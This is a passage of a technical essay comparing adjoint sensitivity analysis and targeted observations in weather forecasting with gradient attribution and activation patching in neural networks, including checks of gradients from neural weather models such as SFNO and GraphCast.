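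Even this small gain depends on the model being perfect. Suppose instead that both starting values were correct and the model wrongly adds 2 to J. The adjoint calculation gives the same correction as before, because it uses only the gradient and the error in J. The forecast is again exactly right, but only because a new error in the starting state cancels the model's error.

In a real forecast, the cancellation takes time to develop. The correction begins as an extra error, which would explain the worse fit in the first hours, and grows into a pattern that offsets the existing forecast error by the second day. Later days also improve because the forecast continues from a state closer to the truth. Lasting improvement is therefore not separate evidence that the correction found the original error.

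In an experiment Barkmeijer describes, researchers at ECMWF left the starting state unchanged and used the same adjoint calculation to find a small constant forcing to add to the model's equations for two days. Over 39 cases, this also improved the forecasts out to ten days. So we can't tell from the forecast error alone whether the starting state or the model was at fault.

Isaksen and colleagues could not determine which problem was most important in their experiments. They list model error, nonlinearity, norms that poorly represent the true analysis errors, and errors in the analysis used for verification. The same ambiguity affects gradient-optimised starting states in neural weather models, which the next section covers.

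### Choosing where to fly

A sensitive region could be a good place for extra measurements even if the adjoint can't identify the error there. The Fronts and Atlantic Storm-Track Experiment (FASTEX) tried this in January and February 1997, when aircraft released dropsondes, instruments that measure the air as they fall, upstream of developing Atlantic storms. In *Adaptive observations in FASTEX IOP-18*, Langland, Gelaro and colleagues call it the first test of such adaptive observing.

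The FASTEX campaign tried several ways of choosing targets. *Targeted observations in FASTEX* (Langland and colleagues, 1999) describes the use of singular vectors. The American centre NCEP tested an ensemble method, which uses an existing set of forecasts to estimate where observations would most help a later forecast for a chosen region. Toth and Szunyogh write that NCEP kept using the ensemble method in later campaigns because of the FASTEX results.

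The early results were encouraging but uneven. In *Forecast skill of the ECMWF model using targeted observations during FASTEX*, Montani, Thorpe and colleagues (1999) found that two-day forecast error fell by about 15% on average across five of the storms. In *Sensitivity to observations applied to FASTEX cases*, Doerenbecher and Bergot (2001) called the campaigns' results quite disappointing because the extra data sometimes improved a forecast strongly and sometimes degraded it just as strongly.

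The North Pacific Experiment (NORPEX) followed in early 1998. *The North Pacific Experiment (NORPEX-98)*, by Langland, Toth and colleagues, reports about 700 soundings from 38 flights, most of them from Hawaii and Alaska. Together with extra satellite winds, the soundings reduced the average two-day forecast error over western North America by about 10%. In individual cases the error fell locally by as much as 50%, but other forecasts got worse. The soundings usually helped less when the analysis already included the full set of satellite winds, which is another example of redundancy between observations.

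In a similar programme the next winter, the dropsondes improved 18 of 25 targeted forecasts and worsened five, according to *The effect of targeted dropsonde observations* (2000). The United States made the flights a regular operation in 2001.

Ten years later, *Impact of Targeted Winter Storm Reconnaissance Dropwindsonde Data* (Hamill, Yang and colleagues, 2013) found that the benefit had gone. It compared runs of ECMWF's assimilation and forecasting system for early 2011 with and without 776 targeted dropsondes. Forecasters had chosen 98 cases in which severe weather seemed possible, and an ensemble method had helped to choose the flight paths. The dropsondes made no significant difference to forecasts for the target regions, North America as a whole or rainfall in the United States. High-priority cases did not seem to benefit more than the others. The test was even slightly biased towards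 the dropsondes at short range, because the analyses used to verify the forecasts included their data.

Hamill and colleagues suggest that the dropsondes had less to add because models and assimilation had improved and there were many more satellite observations. The aircraft may also have covered too little of each sensitive region. They mention an unpublished adjoint calculation for 2012 that estimated a large benefit from the dropsondes in several cases, but nobody had checked it with an observing system experiment.

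These experiments compare flying with not flying. Testing whether the targeting itself works would also require releasing the same number of dropsondes somewhere else.

### Likely error and the assimilation system

A short calculation shows why the most sensitive place may be a poor target. Let g be the sensitivity of J at a site, s the variance of the background error there and r the variance of the instrument's error. If the errors at different sites are independent, the best use of one observation reduces the variance of the error in J by

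g²s² / (s + r)

Compare two sites, each with an instrument whose typical error is 0.5 K:

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity g | 3 | 1 |
| Typical background error | 0.3 K | 1.5 K |
| Reduction in the variance of J's error | 0.21 | 2.03 |

Site A is three times as sensitive, but an observation at site B is more than nine times as useful because the background is much less accurate there.

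The formula also assumes that the assimilation system uses the observation well. In practice, the system spreads each correction to neighbouring grid points, using assumptions about how background errors at different places are related. Suppose J has a sensitivity of 3 at one point and −3 at the next. The first point is 1 K too cold and the second is correct, so the error in J is −3. Given a reading from a perfect thermometer at the first point, the system warms both points by 1 K. The first point is now correct and the second is 1 K too warm, so the error in J is still −3.

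*Observation adjoint sensitivity* found this dependence on scale in forecasts from February 1999 that had unusually large errors over the western United States. It used the adjoints of both the assimilation system and the forecast model. Observations had the most influence on the forecast when they were isolated, when their assumed errors were smaller than the background's, and when the sensitivity pattern was strong and about as broad as the assumed background errors. They had much less influence where the pattern was fine-grained. Targets chosen with both adjoints may therefore differ from those chosen with the forecast model's adjoint alone.

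Errico pointed out that observing a very sensitive region can be harmful, because a small instrument error there, or a slightly wrong assumption about how errors are related, can noticeably degrade the forecast. The FASTEX data support his view that targeting requires a good assimilation system. When researchers reran 20 of the storms with 3D-Var, a system that did not account for how the atmosphere evolves between observations, improvements and deteriorations almost cancelled. With 4D-Var, the same kind of data improved the forecasts by an average of about 10%.

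Isaksen and colleagues doubt that adjoint methods can locate analysis errors precisely enough to guide a few dropsondes. They expect more benefit from a larger number of observations spread over a wider area around the sensitive region.

### A direction that works without being used

People who study neural networks usually want to know what produced an output, and an effective intervention can mislead them in much the same way. They sometimes patch only an activation's component along a chosen direction, rather than replacing the whole activation. Even if the output then changes as though some feature of the input had changed, the network may not represent the feature along that direction.

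Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this conclusion can be wrong. The patch may work by activating a dormant pathway, one that could affect the output but that the network was not using. A network with one input x and three hidden units is enough to show how:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and J = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to J, while h₂ has a strong connection to J but never varies. We now patch a clean run with x = 1 from a run with x = 3, using only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0).

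| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other run | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Clean run after the patch | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The two runs differ by (2, 0, 2), whose component along the patched direction is (1, 1, 0). Adding this component to the clean activations raises J to 3, the same value that changing the input produces, even though h₃ is unchanged. The difference in h₁ causes the patch to activate h₂, which is the same in both runs.

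A more accurate gradient method would not help, because J is linear here. Attribution patching along this direction correctly predicts the full effect of 2. It also correctly assigns the whole effect to h₃ and none to the others when applied to the three units separately. The raw sensitivities are less helpful, because the dormant unit h₂ has the highest one, 2.

The danger is greatest when a researcher searches for the direction that best produces a desired output. This resembles calculating key analysis errors, where the aim is also to find whatever change has the desired effect on J. The remedy may be similar. Isaksen and colleagues checked the hours between the correction and the forecast time for which they had optimised it. A network researcher can check the activations between the patch and the output, and can see whether the patched state resembles one that the network produces. In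 the example the patched state doesn't, because h₂ is zero for every input.

Makelov and colleagues argue that subspace patching needs additional evidence before anyone treats the patched direction as the one the network uses. They did find a direction that seemed genuine when they studied completions of the sentence about John, Mary and the bag, where earlier analysis of the circuit had indicated where to look.

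Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their directions. They also showed that the technical definition of an illusion covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, so a general test based on it can reject good ones. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't change the arithmetic in the three-unit example, where a fully successful patch leaves the only working pathway untouched.

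### Finding a mechanism and changing it

The dormant unit, h₂, may be an excellent place to intervene if the only goal is to control the output. Adding 1 to h₂ raises J by 2, twice as much as adding 1 to h₃. Steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour) can therefore succeed without locating the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues (2023) found a similar mismatch in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used activation patching to locate the layers that seemed to store a fact, then edited the weights of various layers to replace that fact. Edits often worked in layers where patching had not located the fact, and the patching results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Makelov and colleagues suggest that dormant pathways may explain this.

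In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov scored learned features on how well they matched patterns in the input and how clearly they affected the output. Few features scored highly on both. Discarding those with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. A feature's activity on relevant text is therefore weak evidence that steering with it will work. Successful steering is also only weak evidence that the model was relying on the feature.

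Claims about faults in a network need even more caution, because a small push to one activation can turn a wrong answer into a right one by offsetting a mistake made elsewhere, even if the activation was normal. Meteorologists could compare their corrections with observations of the atmosphere, but an activation has no true value outside the network. The nearest substitute is probably to test whether the same push corrects related mistakes on new prompts without making correct answers wrong.

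| Claim | Evidence needed in weather forecasting | Evidence needed in a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| J would respond to a change here | A nonlinear run with a perturbation of realistic size | An actual patch of the size in question |
| The control run's value here produced J | A run with a stated alternative value, and a check of how the change reaches J | A patch with a stated replacement, and a check that the later activations change as they do in ordinary runs |
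| An error lies here | A better fit to independent observations from the first hours | A repair that also works on new prompts and leaves correct answers alone |
| Intervening here is worthwhile | Forecasts with the extra data, without them and with the same amount of data from elsewhere | A trial on new prompts that measures side effects and compares other places to intervene |

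## Checking gradients in neural weather models

Patching a network can show whether a gradient describes that network correctly, but not whether the network's output depends on the right things. For most networks, researchers have nothing else to compare the gradient with. Weather-forecasting networks are an exception, because meteorologists already have adjoints of models built from the atmosphere's physical equations. Researchers can compute sensitivity maps for the same storm with both kinds of model and compare them.

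### From a forecast to a gradient

Most neural weather models are trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a forecast model. The Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), for example, was trained on ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2015. It takes 73 variables, such as temperature and wind at 13 pressure levels, and predicts their values six hours later. For a longer forecast, each output becomes the next input.

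In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) differentiated a 36-hour forecast by running SFNO for six steps, calculating J from the final winds and backpropagating to the starting state. This took minutes on a single processor.

Weather services now use such networks in routine forecasting. *AICON* (2026) describes the German weather service's operational global model. Xiao and colleagues built a network into China's conventional global model to handle only one process, the drag from gravity waves that don't come from mountains. The model's 4D-Var uses the network's adjoint.

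### Storm Xynthia

Baño-Medina and colleagues tested SFNO's gradients on Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. They defined J as the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay at the end of a 36-hour forecast. They compared the gradients with sensitivities that James Doyle and colleagues had computed with the adjoint of the regional model COAMPS and published in 2014.

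The two sets of maps looked very similar. Both showed the greatest sensitivity to moisture along a narrow band of moist air running from west of the Azores towards Portugal, and an S-shaped pattern of sensitivity to the north–south wind. SFNO's maps had coarser patterns and lower peaks.

Two of SFNO's sensitivities were also warning signs. Its J was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues knew of no physical reason for this. J also depended so strongly on geopotential, which describes the height of pressure surfaces, that this dependence partly masked the influence of the other variables. COAMPS calculates geopotential from other variables, so its adjoint offers no direct comparison for geopotential.

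The comparison was only visual, because the models started from different analyses and used different variables and grids. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data, although it made up 0.01% of the samples.

Baño-Medina and colleagues then tested the gradient on SFNO itself. They turned the gradient into a perturbation of realistic size, with maximum changes of about 1 K and 1 m/s. Adding it raised the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s², and subtracting it lowered the energy by about as much. Moving the perturbation 20° west, to a less sensitive area, almost eliminated its effect. These results are good evidence that the gradient described SFNO correctly.

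A single gradient is a first-order estimate whichever model it comes from, so it is misleading for Baño-Medina and colleagues to write that backpropagation, unlike an adjoint, doesn't assume linear growth.

Doyle and Lloveras (2026) cover many more cases in a more recent set of workshop slides, *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*. They report correlations of 0.7 or more between neural and conventional adjoint sensitivities in over 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. A correlation of 0.7 means that one map accounts for about half of the variance in the other, so the maps agree substantially but can still differ greatly in some places.

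### A correct derivative with unphysical patterns

*Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) reports a less favourable comparison of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's neural weather model, with MPAS-A, a physics-based model. GraphCast's derivative passed the ratio test, and the two inner products agreed to 15 digits.

They then perturbed the west–east wind at one point in the core of a jet stream and followed the linear response for six hours. In both models, part of the perturbation moved downstream, though over different distances and with different strengths. In GraphCast, a strong perturbation also remained where it had started, which did not happen in MPAS-A. A wind of 50 m/s carries air more than 1,000 km in six hours, so a perturbation there should not stay in place.

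The adjoint calculation had the same problem. When J was the temperature at one point, MPAS-A's sensitivity to temperature six hours earlier lay upstream in a wave pattern, while GraphCast's lay only at the point itself. The two models agreed better on sensitivity to wind, but GraphCast's sensitivity to humidity was about ten times as strong as MPAS-A's.

The third model, NeuralGCM, solves conventional equations for air movement and uses neural networks for processes such as clouds and radiation. Its gradients had realistic upstream patterns but also noise at various heights, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the networks.

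The MPAS-A adjoint is an imperfect reference because it leaves out processes such as convection. This could explain some of the difference in humidity, but it is less likely to explain the signal that stayed in place. GraphCast's design may be partly responsible for that signal. Like a transformer layer, GraphCast adds a calculated change to the current state, so its derivative contains a copy of the original perturbation unless the learned part cancels it. Training does little to teach the network to cancel a change to one variable at one point, because real weather never changes that way.

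Such errors matter for data assimilation, where the gradient determines how observations correct the starting state. *Long-window 4DVar for reanalysis using a differentiable weather model* (2026) already uses derivatives from a neural weather model in this way to reconstruct past weather.

### Four networks and a matched adjoint

In both comparisons so far, the physical model differed from the network in more than its derivative. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* by training four networks on 50 runs of a simulation and comparing the networks' gradients with the adjoint of the same simulation. The simulation modeled a two-dimensional layer of fluid heated from below, and J was the average temperature in a small region after 20 steps.

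All four networks forecast the fluid well. Their average error stayed below about 12% for 100 steps. Their sensitivities on 20 new runs were much less alike:

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Average relative error of the sensitivities | Average cosine similarity to the adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
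| FNO | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

A cosine similarity of 1 means the patterns are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Three of the networks had an average relative error above 1, which is the error that setting every sensitivity to zero would give. The Swin Transformer had the second-best forecasts, but its sensitivities were no better than those of the network with the worst forecasts.

We can roughly estimate how these errors would affect a perturbation chosen using the network's gradient. If we treat the averages as values for a single map, a similarity of 0.3 and a relative error of 2 imply that the network's sensitivities are about twice as large as the true ones. The chosen perturbation would then produce only 30% of the strongest response possible for its size, and the network would overestimate its effect about sevenfold.

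Chen and colleagues also ran finite perturbations through the simulation and each network. Every network's gradient closely predicted that network's own response. The true adjoint also predicted the simulation's response well, except for the largest perturbations. The networks' errors therefore came mainly from their derivatives rather than nonlinearity.

### How a good forecast can hide a wrong derivative

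Training rewards a network for predicting the next state, which constrains its derivative only indirectly. Suppose that in the real atmosphere J = 2a, and that another quantity, b, equals a in every training example. Three networks that fit these examples perfectly can have quite different gradients:

| | Gradient with respect to (a, b) | Effect of raising both by 1 | Effect of raising only b by 1 |
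|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere: 2a | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Network A: 2a | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Network B: a + b | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Network C: 5a − 3b | (5, −3) | 2 | −3 |

Each gradient exactly describes its own network's sensitivity, but only network A's gradient matches the sensitivity of the atmosphere. As long as a and b change together, nobody can tell the networks apart by their forecasts. Perturbing one variable on its own, as Tian and colleagues did, reveals the difference.

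Many weather variables are closely tied in this way. Outside the tropics, for instance, the pressure field largely determines the large-scale wind. This relationship might explain SFNO's heavy dependence on geopotential. Baño-Medina and colleagues note that earlier studies of other networks attributed similar behaviour to inputs that vary together.

Training can even favour the wrong derivative. If the records of a contain random errors and those of b don't, the most accurate forecast is 2b, although changing b has no physical effect on J. Correcting this would require examples in which a and b differ, not just more data of the same kind. Another option is to train on the derivatives themselves, which Chen and colleagues suggest for future work.

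### Sensitivity to observations

A derivative that is wrong about the atmosphere can still be useful. Laloyaux and colleagues study GraphDOP, which takes observations rather than an analysis as input. One backward pass therefore gives the sensitivity of a forecast to each observation, without the separate adjoint of an assimilation system that the Langland–Baker formula requires. They use these gradients to track how GraphDOP learns during training which places and times matter for a 12-hour forecast.

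A weather centre that forecasts with a network needs to know which observations influence that network. Even if network B is wrong about the physics, measuring b can improve its forecast because b carries information about a. But an estimate of an observation's influence on one network may not apply to another forecasting system, so it is weaker evidence about whether a satellite is worth keeping.

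The choice of J can also make a map of network sensitivity look like a map of errors. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) defines J as the sum of absolute forecast errors and averages the size of its gradient over several years. The derivative of an absolute error is 1 or −1, however large the error, so apart from these signs the gradient is the same as that of the forecast. A large value therefore shows where the forecast responds strongly to the starting state, which is not necessarily where that state was wrong.

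Doyle and Lloveras propose using neural gradients to decide where to make extra observations. For Storm Pedro, which brought flooding to France in February 2026, they calculated the sensitivity of GraphCast's five-day forecast error. The sensitive areas tilted upstream with height, as they do in conventional adjoints. More than 20 research flights between 13 and 19 February, before and during the storm, provided many observations for studying the case. Testing whether such maps improve targeting would still require comparing forecasts with and without the extra data, as in the earlier aircraft campaigns.

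### Starting states for a heatwave

Neural gradients have also revived the search for starting states that would have given a better forecast. Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, repeatedly adjusted GraphCast's starting state along the gradient of its forecast error. The procedure resembles the calculation of key analysis errors, which also requires analyses from after the forecast began. It reduced the ten-day error by 85%, according to their later paper. Starting Pangu-Weather, a different neural model, from the adjusted state improved its forecast by a similar amount. They took this as a sign that the adjustments were not mainly compensating for errors in GraphCast.

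Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, reached a different conclusion. They ran eight neural models from GraphCast's optimised state and from another state that had produced a good forecast in a conventional model. Forecast accuracy varied widely. They also found, in 1,000-member ensembles with NeuralGCM, that more than one starting state led to an accurate long forecast. They suggest that the optimised states may improve forecasts by cancelling model errors rather than by being closer to the true state of the atmosphere.

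Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, then repeated the experiment for 732 starting times in 2020. They first optimised the forecast over two days and then extended the period three days at a time, because it is hard to optimise a long forecast from the start using its gradients. The ten-day error fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case.

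Much less of the improvement carried over to Pangu-Weather than in the heatwave study. Four days into the forecast, the optimised states reduced error by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather, where some forecasts got worse. Vonich and Hakim now conclude that the corrections include both real improvements to the analysis and adjustments specific to GraphCast.

These percentages don't show how much of the correction was real. Pangu-Weather uses only one of GraphCast's two starting times, lacks some of its variables and has a finer grid, so useful parts of the correction may have been lost. But both networks learned from ERA5 and may share some errors, in which case a false correction would carry over from GraphCast to Pangu-Weather.

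Balloon measurements provide some independent support for the average correction. They suggest that ERA5 underestimates part of the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and the correction strengthens this circulation. But adding the average correction alone reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the benefit came from adjustments specific to each forecast, for which the balloon measurements provide no support.

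Vonich and Hakim also consider whether the optimised states are adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to make a network fail. They argue this is unlikely because their method reduces the error, whereas an adversarial attack increases it. This argument is weak because an attacker can also minimise the difference between a network's output and a chosen wrong answer. Their stronger argument is that a 14-day forecast has to match 56 successive states of the atmosphere, which would be hard to achieve with adversarial changes. A more direct test would be to compare the first hours of the optimised forecasts with independent observations, as Isaksen and colleagues did for key analysis errors.

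Observations can't provide even that test for an event that never happened. In *Constructing extreme heatwave storylines with differentiable climate models*, Whittaker and Di Luca (2026) used NeuralGCM's gradients to find starting states that lead to worst-case heatwaves. Such a search can produce extreme heatwaves through a model's errors as easily as through its physics, so a different model should also reproduce the most extreme results.

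### The missing growth of very small errors

The derivative that gives a network's sensitivities also determines how small errors grow in its forecasts. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig compared forecasts from nearly identical starting states to test whether neural models reproduce the butterfly effect. According to Vonich and Hakim's summary, errors in Pangu-Weather doubled about once a day, much as in physics-based models, but without the much faster initial growth that normally occurs at small scales.

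Vonich and Hakim found similar behaviour in GraphCast. When they added random noise about a quarter as large as typical analysis errors to the geopotential, the difference between the forecasts shrank at first, then doubled about once a day from the third day. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) notes that the neural model Aurora also lacks the expected rapid growth. After tests of four newer models that produce ranges of possible forecasts, the paper concludes that future models need better physical constraints.

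The missing growth of small errors may make neural gradients look more reliable than they are. Doyle and Lloveras say that GraphCast's gradients remain valid for ten days or more, far beyond the range of conventional adjoints. If small errors don't grow quickly in a network, its response to them can stay linear for a long time even if the atmosphere's doesn't. At ten days, no conventional adjoint is reliable enough to check the gradient against.

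Vonich and Hakim propose that the networks might be right. They found starting states that gave skilful forecasts of the real atmosphere for more than 30 days, which suggests to them that small-scale errors only weakly affect large weather systems. But if the optimised states partly cancel model errors, the skill of these forecasts is weaker evidence about the atmosphere. The question remains open. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether such behaviour is a feature or a bug.

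### When there is no physical reference

Chen and colleagues also examined a case without a matched adjoint. The network CTEFNet uses 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data to predict sea surface temperatures in the central tropical Pacific, which rise during El Niño. Chen and colleagues averaged its gradients over 11 El Niño events and checked them in three ways:

- The main patterns persisted when they left out each of the three strongest events in turn.
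- Perturbing the inputs in three ocean regions changed the prediction by about as much as the gradients implied.
- The patterns matched known precursors of El Niño, such as westerly winds over the tropical Pacific and cool water in the tropical North Atlantic.

The paper describes the last result as consistency with known physics, not direct validation. The perturbation test provides no evidence about the real ocean, because even the Swin Transformer's poor sensitivities passed a test of this kind. The match with known precursors is better evidence, but a network could learn to use a precursor that accompanies El Niño without causing it, and its gradient would look just as plausible.

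Attribution in a language model usually aims to explain the network itself, so the lack of a physical reference matters less. If a gradient suggests that an attention head raises the logit for "Mary", patching the head can test that directly. Checking whether the model relies on the right information is harder. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness correctly, but its answer depends on the name of a clinic that often appears alongside that illness in its training data. An accurate attribution would reveal this dependence, but recognising that the clinic's name is a poor reason for the diagnosis requires medical knowledge.

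Judging an attribution method by whether its results look sensible is also risky. GraphCast's unphysical signal was part of a correctly computed derivative, and the Swin Transformer's fragmented sensitivities accurately predicted its responses. A method that produced smoother, more plausible maps for these networks could have been less faithful to them. Similarly, a researcher who prefers the language model attribution that highlights the words a person would have used could be choosing a less faithful one.

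Some tasks do have a known correct dependence. In an addition problem, raising one of the numbers by 1 should raise the answer by 1, whatever the surrounding text. For the diagnosis, a researcher can test which cue the model relies on by writing prompts in which the symptoms point to one illness and the clinic's name to another. Examples in which a and b differ would distinguish the three networks above in the same way. Such prompts can only test the cues the researcher thought to separate.
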